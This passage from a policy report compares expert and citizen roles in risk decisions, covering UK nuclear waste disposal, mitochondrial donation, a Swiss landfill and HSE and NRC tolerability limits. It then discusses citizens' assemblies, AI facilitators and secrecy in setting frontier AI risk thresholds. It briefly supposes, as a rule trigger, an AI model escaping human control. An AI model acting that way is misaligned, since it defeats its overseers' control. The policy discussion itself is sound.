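| Local amenity | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| Jobs and local economy | 0.9% | 0.6% |

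An option's total is the sum of its scores on each criterion, multiplied by that criterion's weight. Deep disposal (burying the waste hundreds of metres down) scored well above storage on CoRWM's weights. It still came first in the environmental groups' test, which also lowered some of its scores, but underground storage near existing sites was very close behind.

Storage did better on flexibility, because later generations could still change their minds. CoRWM calculated that flexibility would need about 35% of the total weight for storage to win. If the other weights shrink in proportion, the two options tie when

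0.35 × storage's lead on flexibility = 0.65 × disposal's average lead on everything else

Storage's lead on flexibility was a little less than twice disposal's average lead on the other criteria. Someone would prefer storage only if they valued flexibility more than twice as highly as the committee did.

The calculation left out the most disputed question, which was whether disposal would be safe in the long term. Nobody expected stores to last beyond 300 years, so the members compared the options only over that period and judged long-term safety separately. The score for "burden on future generations" assumed that a buried repository would not leak badly, which opponents doubted.

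The members then ranked the options by overall judgment, without adding up scores. For most kinds of waste, a large majority again preferred deep disposal. They were confident in its long-term safety and doubted that society could guard and repair waste stores for centuries. In July 2006 CoRWM recommended deep disposal, with secure storage until a repository was ready. It also recommended more research and a search for communities willing to host the repository.

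### What the citizens changed

For high-level waste, disposal won under every set of weights that CoRWM tested, so the lay weights did not decide the main result. The result for uranium, which is potentially less hazardous and could be reused as fuel, was much closer, and slightly different weights for burden and flexibility would have put underground storage first. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an international body that promotes nuclear power, had already reported in 1999 that waste specialists widely agreed that deep disposal was safe.

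Citizens had a clearer effect on the committee's advice about how long a repository should stay open. Many liked "phased" disposal, which keeps the repository open for up to 300 years so that people can retrieve the waste. All the committee's members preferred early closure because they thought an open repository would burden later generations for little benefit. But they disagreed about whether to recommend it against the public's apparent wishes, and in the end they stated their preference and left the decision open.

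The public's wishes were hard to interpret. In one public exercise, 61% chose options that allowed retrieval and 60% chose forms of disposal. Phased disposal counted towards both figures, so supporters of storage and of disposal could each claim a majority. CoRWM asked again in the final round, and citizens appeared to confirm that they wanted disposal.

Participants also changed the process. They asked to question specialists before assessing anything, and their calls for openness led the committee to set its weights in public. In the last round of comments, Greenpeace (2006) objected that the draft made burial look more urgent than safe packaging and storage. The committee afterwards expanded its advice on storage, though other participants had also asked for this.

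Outside opinion of the process was mostly favourable. An evaluator hired by CoRWM judged the scoring exercise valid and useful, despite its limitations. The committee's decision analysts, in *Nuclear risk management on stage*, call the advice "remarkably well-received", although they were assessing work they had taken part in. Some scientists were much less happy. In 2005 ministers dismissed one member, Keith Baverstock, and another, David Ball, resigned. Both had complained that the committee neglected scientific expertise.

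### The search for a site

In October 2006, the UK Government (2006) accepted that the advice would "inspire confidence" and was practicable. Its 2008 white paper, *Managing Radioactive Waste Safely*, set out a search for a disposal site among communities that volunteered. Scotland's government had rejected deep disposal in 2007 in favour of near-surface storage, so the agreement did not cover the whole UK.

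Three councils in Cumbria, the county that contains Sellafield, joined the search. In January 2013 the two borough councils voted to continue, but the county council voted to stop, which ended the process. CoRWM had recommended that communities be able to withdraw and that elected bodies approve the main decisions. But it had not specified what counted as a community or who had the right to withdraw, and both questions became critical when the two levels of local government disagreed.

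Few people outside the process seem to have learned what its participants learned. In CoRWM's *Analysis of Call for Evidence Responses*, a campaign group cites a 2012 poll in which 80% of people around Sellafield knew little or nothing about the proposed repository. The group also objected that the plans had come to include waste from new reactors. Ministers had backed new reactors in 2008, so the public was now considering a different problem from the one the citizens' panels had discussed.

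CoRWM (2013) advised the government to make the next search as simple as possible, with few decision points and continuous engagement. Ministers restarted the search in 2018. The South Copeland GDF Community Partnership, in Cumbria, formed in December 2021 and held a trial public forum in September 2023 (*Community Forum Report*, 2024).

The decision to bury the waste has lasted much better than the search for a site. CoRWM's *Why Geological Disposal?* (2018) still supports burial, though the committee is defending its own earlier advice. The specialists' estimates have not failed either, but the important ones concern leaks hundreds of thousands of years from now and so remain untested.

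### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria, the structures in cells that release energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA. Faults in that DNA pass from mother to child and can cause severe, sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' main genetic material into an egg or embryo from a donor with healthy mitochondria. British law did not allow clinics to use such embryos, so ministers had to decide whether to ask Parliament to change it.

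The UK consulted experts and the public in parallel. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, convened scientists in 2011, 2013 and 2014 to review the techniques' safety and effectiveness. They found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for further experiments. In 2012 ministers had the HFEA run a public dialogue. Recruited members of the public met twice in workshops in Newcastle, Cardiff and London, and the HFEA added a survey, open meetings, a patient group and an open questionnaire.

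Ministers and the regulator asked only whether to allow two particular techniques for families at risk of serious disease. That was easier to answer than the general question about altering human genes that many opponents wanted to discuss.

In 2013 the HFEA, which had organised the consultation, concluded that there was broad support for the techniques, provided that they were safe enough and clinics used them under strict control. Marcy Darnovsky, an American campaigner on genetic technologies, objected in the journal *Nature* that most people who answered the open questionnaire were opposed. As in GM Nation?, people who chose to respond were more hostile than those the organisers recruited. The questionnaire is poor evidence of overall public opinion, but it showed that a committed minority remained opposed.

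Parliament approved mitochondrial donation in February 2015, by 382 votes to 128 in the Commons and 280 to 48 in the Lords. Only licensed clinics may offer the treatment, and the HFEA must approve each case. These rules fit the conditions workshop participants had set, although a cautious regulator would probably have wanted them anyway. Lay judgement made the decision easier to defend, but there is little sign that it reversed any decision.

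The scientists' estimates have held up so far. They had warned that a few faulty mitochondria might be carried over with the parents' DNA, and after another review in 2016 the HFEA allowed cautious use. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. All the children were developing normally, and three had detectable faulty mitochondria at levels well below those expected to cause disease. Eight children are too few to rule out rare effects and too young to rule out late ones, but the law has lasted and doctors can keep comparing the predictions with results.

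### A landfill in Aargau

In the early 1990s, the Swiss canton of Aargau needed a landfill site in its east. Its technical staff had narrowed the search to about a dozen places, and the canton asked Renn's team to help local people compare them. The canton had therefore framed the question as where to put a landfill, not whether to have one.

The team set up four panels of members from the candidate communities. In 1993 the panels agreed on criteria, studied the technical evidence and ranked the sites. This departed from Renn's three steps because the participants represented communities with something to lose and were not a random sample of citizens. Even so, each panel reached a unanimous recommendation, and representatives of the top-ranked community accepted it.

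Lay people shaped this result more directly than in either British case because they produced the ranking themselves. But no separate panel of engineers ranked the same sites, so nobody knows whether experts alone would have chosen differently. Engineers can at least check a forecast about the ground beneath a landfill by drilling.

Most of the evidence for success comes from Renn, Thomas Webler and Hans Kastenholz, who ran or studied the process for the organising team. They make a good case that people can agree on an unwelcome facility when they see every candidate site treated the same way. But they document only the agreement itself, which is weaker evidence of success than a landfill that opened and that its neighbours still accepted years later would be.

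| | Radioactive waste | Mitochondrial donation | Aargau landfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question | Ministers | Ministers and regulator | Canton |
| Lay people's task | Comment on criteria, weights and options | Say whether and how to allow it | Rank the sites |
| Effect of lay judgement | Kept phased disposal open | Supported a decision already under way | Produced the ranking |
| Expert estimates | Too long-term to test | Sound so far, in few children | Testable by drilling |
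| Did the decision last? | Method yes, site search no | Yes | Agreement documented, later outcome less so |

### How uncertainty and dissent reached the lay panels

A panel judging a rare catastrophe needs to know how unsure the experts are and what dissenting experts think. CoRWM's citizens heard specialists with different views, but the scoring conveyed uncertainty poorly. Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, argue that explicit probabilities would have strengthened this part of the work. Morton had helped run the scoring as a consultant, so he is partly criticising his own project.

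An invented example shows why single scores are awkward for catastrophes. Suppose one store is certain to score 80 out of 100 for safety, while another has a 99% chance of scoring 81 and a 1% chance of failing completely and scoring 0. The second store has a slightly higher average, 80.2 (0.99 × 81), even though its failure might kill thousands of people. The score can't reflect the scale of that harm because it can't go below zero.

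CoRWM partly made up for this by rerunning its calculations with the highest and lowest scores and weights that people had suggested. This shows whether a ranking is fragile, but not how likely the bad case is. Probabilities would have had limits too, because the estimated probability of a leak in 200,000 years depends heavily on the model behind it. The paired scores in deliberative mapping are a reasonable compromise when experts can describe a bad case but can't say how probable it is.

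Dissenting views reached the citizens unevenly. Fewer environmental campaigners joined the specialist workshops than CoRWM had hoped, especially the one on safety, and the committee admits that this may have made the scores look more settled than they were. To compensate, it invited comments on the scores. Its final report also describes a dispute over how harmful radiation is. In the worst case the industry modelled, the most exposed people would receive about five times the UK's average natural dose. The Low Level Radiation Campaign, a pressure group, argued that such doses were much more harmful than official bodies believed, and its later figures would have multiplied the risk by about 25. Most committee members were unconvinced because the campaign had not published the basis for these figures, but one thought they might be right.

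The HFEA's scientists published agreed reviews, which listed the experiments still needed but showed little of how much individual members disagreed. Renn's Group Delphi handles dissent better because it gives citizens the experts' reasons for disagreeing along with their scores. This would matter a great deal for AI, where experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ widely.

None of the three cases involved a disaster that could strike within a few years and leave no chance to correct mistakes. Doctors could treat a few patients and wait, and CoRWM could recommend decades of storage while research continued. Organisers of a panel on frontier AI might have neither option, and CoRWM's process alone took more than two and a half years.

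### The missing controls

Few researchers have compared a hybrid design with experts or lay people working alone. None of these three cases included this comparison, and the Carnegie Mellon tests also lacked it because all their groups used the same method.

A fair trial would give the same options and evidence to three sets of groups: experts only, citizens only, and citizens who receive and can challenge experts' estimates. Researchers would repeat each version several times, include some factual questions with known answers, and ask people outside the process which decision they would accept. CoRWM would have been a good candidate because specialists favoured deep disposal before it started. A control group could have shown whether its public programme gained more acceptance for deep disposal than an expert report would have.

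## Who should decide how much AI risk is acceptable, and how fast

A government may have only weeks to decide whether a company can release a new AI model, whereas CoRWM had years to consider radioactive waste. The government needs an estimate of the danger and a tolerability threshold, the level of risk above which an activity may not continue unchanged. Companies now set most of these thresholds for frontier AI, and several proposals from 2026 would let ordinary people help set them.

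### Why an estimate does not give a threshold

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, distinguishes tolerable risks from acceptable ones. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) defines a tolerable risk as one that people are willing to live with for some benefit, trusting that somebody controls it and keeps trying to reduce it. An acceptable risk is one they are prepared to take more or less as it is.

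This gives two boundaries. Above the upper one, the regulator forbids the activity. Below the lower one, it asks for little more. In between, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the next one would cost far more than its benefit justifies. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives these guideline figures:

| Risk | Boundary | Chance per year |
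|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | Upper | 1 in 1,000 |
| Death of a member of the public | Upper | 1 in 10,000 |
| Death of a resident in planned housing near a chemical plant | HSE advises against building | 1 in 100,000 |
| Death of a worker or member of the public | Lower | 1 in 1 million |
| One accident at an industrial site that kills 50 or more | Upper | 1 in 5,000 |

None of these figures follows from an estimate of how dangerous something is. The upper limit for workers is about the risk the most exposed miners already ran, and the limit for the public is about the risk of dying in traffic. Planned housing gets a stricter figure because refusing permission costs much less than making an existing plant or neighbourhood safer. The same reasoning would support a stricter threshold for an unreleased AI model than for one that millions of people already use.

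Applying the figures to AI shows how much the choice of threshold matters. LEAP's median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. Over the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, that averages about 1 in 1,500 per year.

- If a tenth of humanity died, each person's risk would be about 1 in 15,000 per year, just inside HSE's limit for the public.
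- If everyone died, each person's risk would be about 1 in 1,500, well over the limit.
- In either case, the event would be more than three times as likely as HSE tolerates for an accident that kills 50 people.

HSE wrote the 50-death criterion for industrial sites and warns that it may not be suitable even for dam failures, so this comparison does not establish whether AI risk is acceptable. But the same estimate passes one test and fails another, and skill at forecasting does not help anyone choose between them.

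HSE also says that its individual limits "rarely bite", because most industries do much better than the limits require and public concern often makes a risk unacceptable before it reaches them. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1.5 million each year, which is below even the lower boundary. HSE still took firm action, because some of the victims were tenants whose landlords had skipped cheap safety checks.

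### Who set the limits for nuclear power

The British limits began with a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. HSE published a first version in February 1988, invited comments, and released them all that November. A second inquiry, into a reactor planned at Hinkley Point, examined the document closely before HSE revised it in 1992.

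According to HSE, final judgements about tolerability are "not matters for experts alone" and belong to the people who bear the risks. In practice, officials and specialists set the numbers and the public commented on them. A 1999 discussion draft drew more than 150 responses, many of which combined the views of several interested parties. HSE took these responses into account in the 2001 document.

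Elected politicians had a larger role in the 50-death criterion. HSE based it on the industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable.

In the US, experts also wrote the first draft of nuclear safety goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* reports that the agency's panel of technical advisers, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, called for numerical goals soon after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and proposed a trial set in 1980. The history calls setting such criteria a "predominantly social and political task".

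Some of the committee's proposals were value judgements. It gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000. It also proposed spending up to $1 million to prevent a delayed death from cancer and up to $5 million to prevent an early death.

The NRC published a draft policy for comment in 1982, began trying out a revised version in 1983 and adopted the final goals in 1986. For people living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes. The NRC translates these limits into annual risks of about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. It left the extra weight for large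 accidents out of the final health goals. *Comments on NUREG-0880*, one of the responses to the NRC, opposes any attempt by the agency to promote a policy that defines acceptable risks.

Governments can also change such rules long after they set them. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed dropping "as low as reasonably achievable", the American version of the British principle, from its radiation rules. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) links the proposal to a presidential order from May 2025. The NRC's chairman said the change removed ambiguity and left dose limits as they were. The government had changed its view of how much caution is justified, though the evidence on radiation may not have changed much.

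### Who sets them for frontier AI

AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model can do, because testers can measure that. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before releasing a model that reached the "High" level in a risk category, the company needed safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of such harm. The framework set no maximum acceptable probability. The company's leadership made the decision, with advice from an internal group and oversight from a board committee.

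The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also leaves the most important choice, how much risk to accept, to companies. Signing is voluntary, but it gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company then defines its own tiers of risk, explains why it considers a given level acceptable and adds a safety margin. The EU's AI Office can question the reasoning, but the code sets no numerical limit comparable to HSE's 1 in 10,000.

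The EU has set some of the priorities, while companies propose how much risk is acceptable. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about 1,000 participants, mainly companies, academics and campaign groups. As in nuclear power, the public commented on a text that specialists had written.

### Dividing the work by task

Under a 2026 proposal, citizens' assemblies would say what society values and how much risk it will accept for those things, set limits on emergency powers in advance, and later review whether officials and companies acted properly. Specialists would diagnose incidents, because that takes speed, technical knowledge and sometimes secret information.

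Suppose a citizens' assembly decides that the government may suspend an AI model for 14 days if the model escapes human control, after which the legislature must vote. Because the citizens have already deliberated, officials can act within hours of an incident. A second assembly can later check whether officials respected the limit.

But the specialists' diagnosis determines which of the assembly's rules apply. If they call the incident a configuration error instead of an escape, the government has no power to act. Experts can agree on what happened and still classify it differently, as the two definitions of loss of control at the start of this report show. An assembly would therefore need to define its triggers with specialists' help and test them on past incidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. Reviewers also need the original records, or they will mostly be judging the specialists'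 account.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a much larger process that would write a "global constitution" for AI:

1. AI models ask hundreds of millions of people what they want the technology to do and what it must never do, then draft a statement within months. The results could be broken down by region to keep disagreements visible.
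2. People from around the world discuss the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, amends or replaces the earlier text.

Each tier is slower than the one before and can correct it. If time runs out before the later tiers finish, there will at least be a first draft. Courts could not enforce the result, but Landemore hopes it would gain force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, with governments and campaigners citing it until it became hard to ignore.

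Companies would run the first tier because they already have the users. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. Landemore accepts that the participants might not represent humanity and that readers could not easily see how a model turned their answers into a text.

A first draft may also be harder to replace than the plan assumes. *World citizen assembly about AI announcement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical world climate assembly in the early 1970s that called air pollution important and climate change a long-term problem. People might have cited that verdict for decades. The post also predicts that AI safety would not come up in most assemblies outside a few countries. A quick global draft could therefore cover jobs and privacy at length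 but include very little about catastrophe, and governments could take the omission as permission.

Even a good draft might not contain a risk threshold. "AI must never endanger humanity" would win broad support, but a regulator couldn't use it to decide whether to allow a 0.01% risk.

### Evaluators and a global witness

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argued that neither companies nor countries will slow AI development unless they trust their rivals to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just called for slower progress, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

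They compare the situation to a "stag hunt" from game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. These invented payoffs show a developer's choice:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 2 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 2, so the developer should slow down if p is above 50%. Better evidence about the rival is enough to persuade the developer, so nobody has to be forced. Evaluators can supply some of that evidence, but Landemore and Tang point out that the companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they use, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. They want a global citizens' assembly, independent of companies and governments, to serve as a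 witness that everyone can believe.

The argument fails if the payoffs are different. Suppose racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 2. The developer then does better by racing no matter what the rival does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness can change that. President Trump seems to see the race this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead is worth less than it looks if it might ruin the leader as well. Whether their reply holds depends on how likely ruin is, which the experts dispute.

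The five US polls that Hendrix compares suggest that many voters would accept a slower pace. Between 55% and 77% of adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls indicate only broadly how people might judge particular proposals. None of these figures shows how much medical progress people would give up for a given cut in risk.

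An assembly is also poorly placed to verify technical facts, because its members could not inspect a data centre themselves and would have to trust the evaluators too. They could more usefully decide who should appoint the evaluators and what they should measure.

### A citizens' track at the UN

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to connect community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to international AI talks. Its supporters include Connected by Data, which acts as its interim secretariat, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. In July 2026 the campaign launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies.

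This is the most modest of the proposals and probably the easiest to start, since it adds to meetings that governments already hold. But those meetings don't license models or set limits on risk, so a citizens' track could influence the agenda without affecting the release of any model. Results from local assemblies would also be hard to combine. If one town discusses schools and another discusses surveillance, their reports can't show how either town would rank the risk of a pandemic.

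The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* objects more broadly to the focus on random selection and deliberation, and favours studying enduring democratic publics and how they shape collective behaviour. This matters for thresholds because an assembly disbands when its work is done. If a later government wants to weaken the limit, as the NRC's radiation proposal shows can happen, other people will have to defend it.

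### Models change faster than assemblies meet

Even the nuclear regulators were slow. HSE took about two years to produce its first figures, and the NRC took seven years to get from its advisers' recommendation to its final goals. Anthropic, by comparison, put three versions of its safety policy into effect in less than three months of 2026.

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* suggests that deliberation may be a way to slow decisions down just enough to make them legitimate and safe. That works only if developers have to wait for the assembly's answer, because otherwise the assembly will be discussing outdated models.

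However, a threshold need not change as often as an estimate. In 2001, HSE kept its 1988 limit for workers, while reactors and assessment methods had changed. Citizens could therefore help set a limit on harm every few years, and specialists could assess each new model against it. The specialists would also have to translate the limit into tests they can run. The NRC does this for reactors by estimating how often the core would be damaged, because that is easier than estimating deaths among people living nearby.

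The assembly and the legislature would also need to decide in advance whose estimates count and how to combine them. Suppose they set the highest tolerable chance of a catastrophe at 1%. The five estimates in the earlier pooling example combine to 0.72%, 1% or 9.2%, depending on the method, so whoever picks the method after seeing the estimates decides whether the company may release the model.

A standing panel could handle cases that the rules didn't foresee. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a US council of 100 people, chosen by lot for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three "constitutions", documents setting out the values a company trains its models to follow. The drafts would come from AI companies, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. To sell a model to the federal government,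 a company would have to train it on one of the three. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, could call the council back if advances in AI capabilities made its choices outdated.

The council would have leverage because few companies would want to lose government contracts, and its members would not need a new briefing for every question. But companies could pick the least demanding of the three documents. A constitution also describes how a model should behave without limiting how much risk its release may create, so the council would have to set that limit as a second task. Members who spend two years with officials and company experts may also come to think like them.

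### Some evidence is too dangerous to share

In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on December 5, they did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

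An ordinary citizens' panel could not check that reassurance. Showing its members the details would make each of them a possible leak, and without the details they would have to take the companies' and the government's word. Publishing the evidence so that everyone could follow the argument made it possible to correct WASH-1400, but that approach does not work when the evidence itself could be used as a weapon.

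A few lay panel members could get security clearance and question the specialists directly. But vetting takes time and tends to exclude people with foreign ties, debts or criminal records, so the cleared group would resemble the population less closely. Its members also couldn't give the public their full reasons, so everyone else would have to defer to them almost blindly, in Lafont's terms.

Citizens can usually set a threshold without knowing how an attack works. They need to know roughly what an attacker could do, how many people the attack would harm and how long a repair would take. A panel whose members mostly lack security clearance could set the threshold from a summary of these points, while a few cleared members checked that the summary was fair. This would not work for every secret, because sometimes just knowing that a weakness exists tells an attacker where to look.

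Secrecy causes the most difficulty for a global assembly, because neither the US nor the Chinese government is likely to share ways of breaking codes with members from the other country. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If that is right, secrecy only gives people time to repair systems, and a panel could review the decision once the repairs are finished.

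### Companies as hosts and sponsors

AI companies have the money, data and users that a large public process needs, but they also have a stake in its result. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's 2023 programme on public input, says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. She wants the UN to guarantee that a process started by technology companies does not end up belonging to them. But the UN would take over only in the third tier, after companies had asked the questions and written the first draft.

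Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which a company consults people for show. He also describes an earlier experiment in which Facebook let users vote on some of its policies. It failed because too few people voted, which made the result easy to dismiss, though Facebook had also chosen what they could vote on.

Money is the easier problem to fix. Governments could charge every frontier developer a fee and give it to an independent body that recruits members, writes the questions and chooses the witnesses. Companies would still give evidence, since they know their models best, but they could not drop a question they disliked. Legislatures could also promise to vote formally on the result, so that the advice would no longer need a company's approval to have any effect.

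Companies' influence is harder to remove when their models do the summarising. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries. The models' responses often reflected more extreme values than the average person's and tended to flatten moral differences. Organisers could run participants' answers through several companies' models and publish any disagreements, but that would not reveal a bias that all the models share. Having people read a random sample of the original answers would be a better check.

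### AI facilitators

Interest in AI facilitation comes mostly from the limits of ordinary assemblies. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide, but describes them as slow, costly and hard to scale. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members. An AI facilitator can translate, summarise and run thousands of small discussions at once.

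The best-known system is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine". Participants write their opinions, and the system drafts statements that the group might support, then revises the leading draft in response to participants' criticisms. In experiments Google DeepMind published in 2024, participants tended to prefer its statements to those of human mediators. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) asks whether people would still take part in good faith if the result had real political consequences, and whether trust in the system would survive political attack. People who know that a model is looking for common ground might exaggerate their views to pull the statement towards their own position.

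Many people are also wary of using AI to run deliberations before they take part in one. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people who matched the German adult population on age, gender, region and education. Each person read descriptions of six tasks in running a deliberation, three done by AI and three by humans, assigned at random. When AI did the task, people were less willing to take part and expected the deliberation to be worse. Both ratings fell by about 0.3 points from averages near 4, or roughly 0.15 standard deviations for willingness and 0.22 for expected quality.

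The effects are small, and the respondents were reacting to descriptions, not to a system they had used. Using one might change some of their minds, as the Google DeepMind results suggest. But people were especially reluctant to let AI summarise and organise arguments, the jobs researchers most want to give it. They minded AI fact-checkers no more than human ones.

The reluctance was also uneven. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found little or no penalty among people who saw large benefits and few risks in AI, and a larger one among people who worried about it. This matters more for a panel on AI risk than for one on transport, because it could distort the panel's answer. Suppose the population is evenly split, and organisers invite 500 worried people and 500 unworried ones. If 8% of the worried people and 12% of the unworried people accept, the panel will have 40 worried members and 60 unworried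 ones.

Organisers could set a quota to include enough people who are worried about AI, though those who accept the invitation may still be less worried than those who refuse. They could also offer human facilitators to anyone who wants them and use AI only for translation and transcripts. That would be slower and cost more, but setting a threshold that should last for years does not require a billion people to discuss it in a week.
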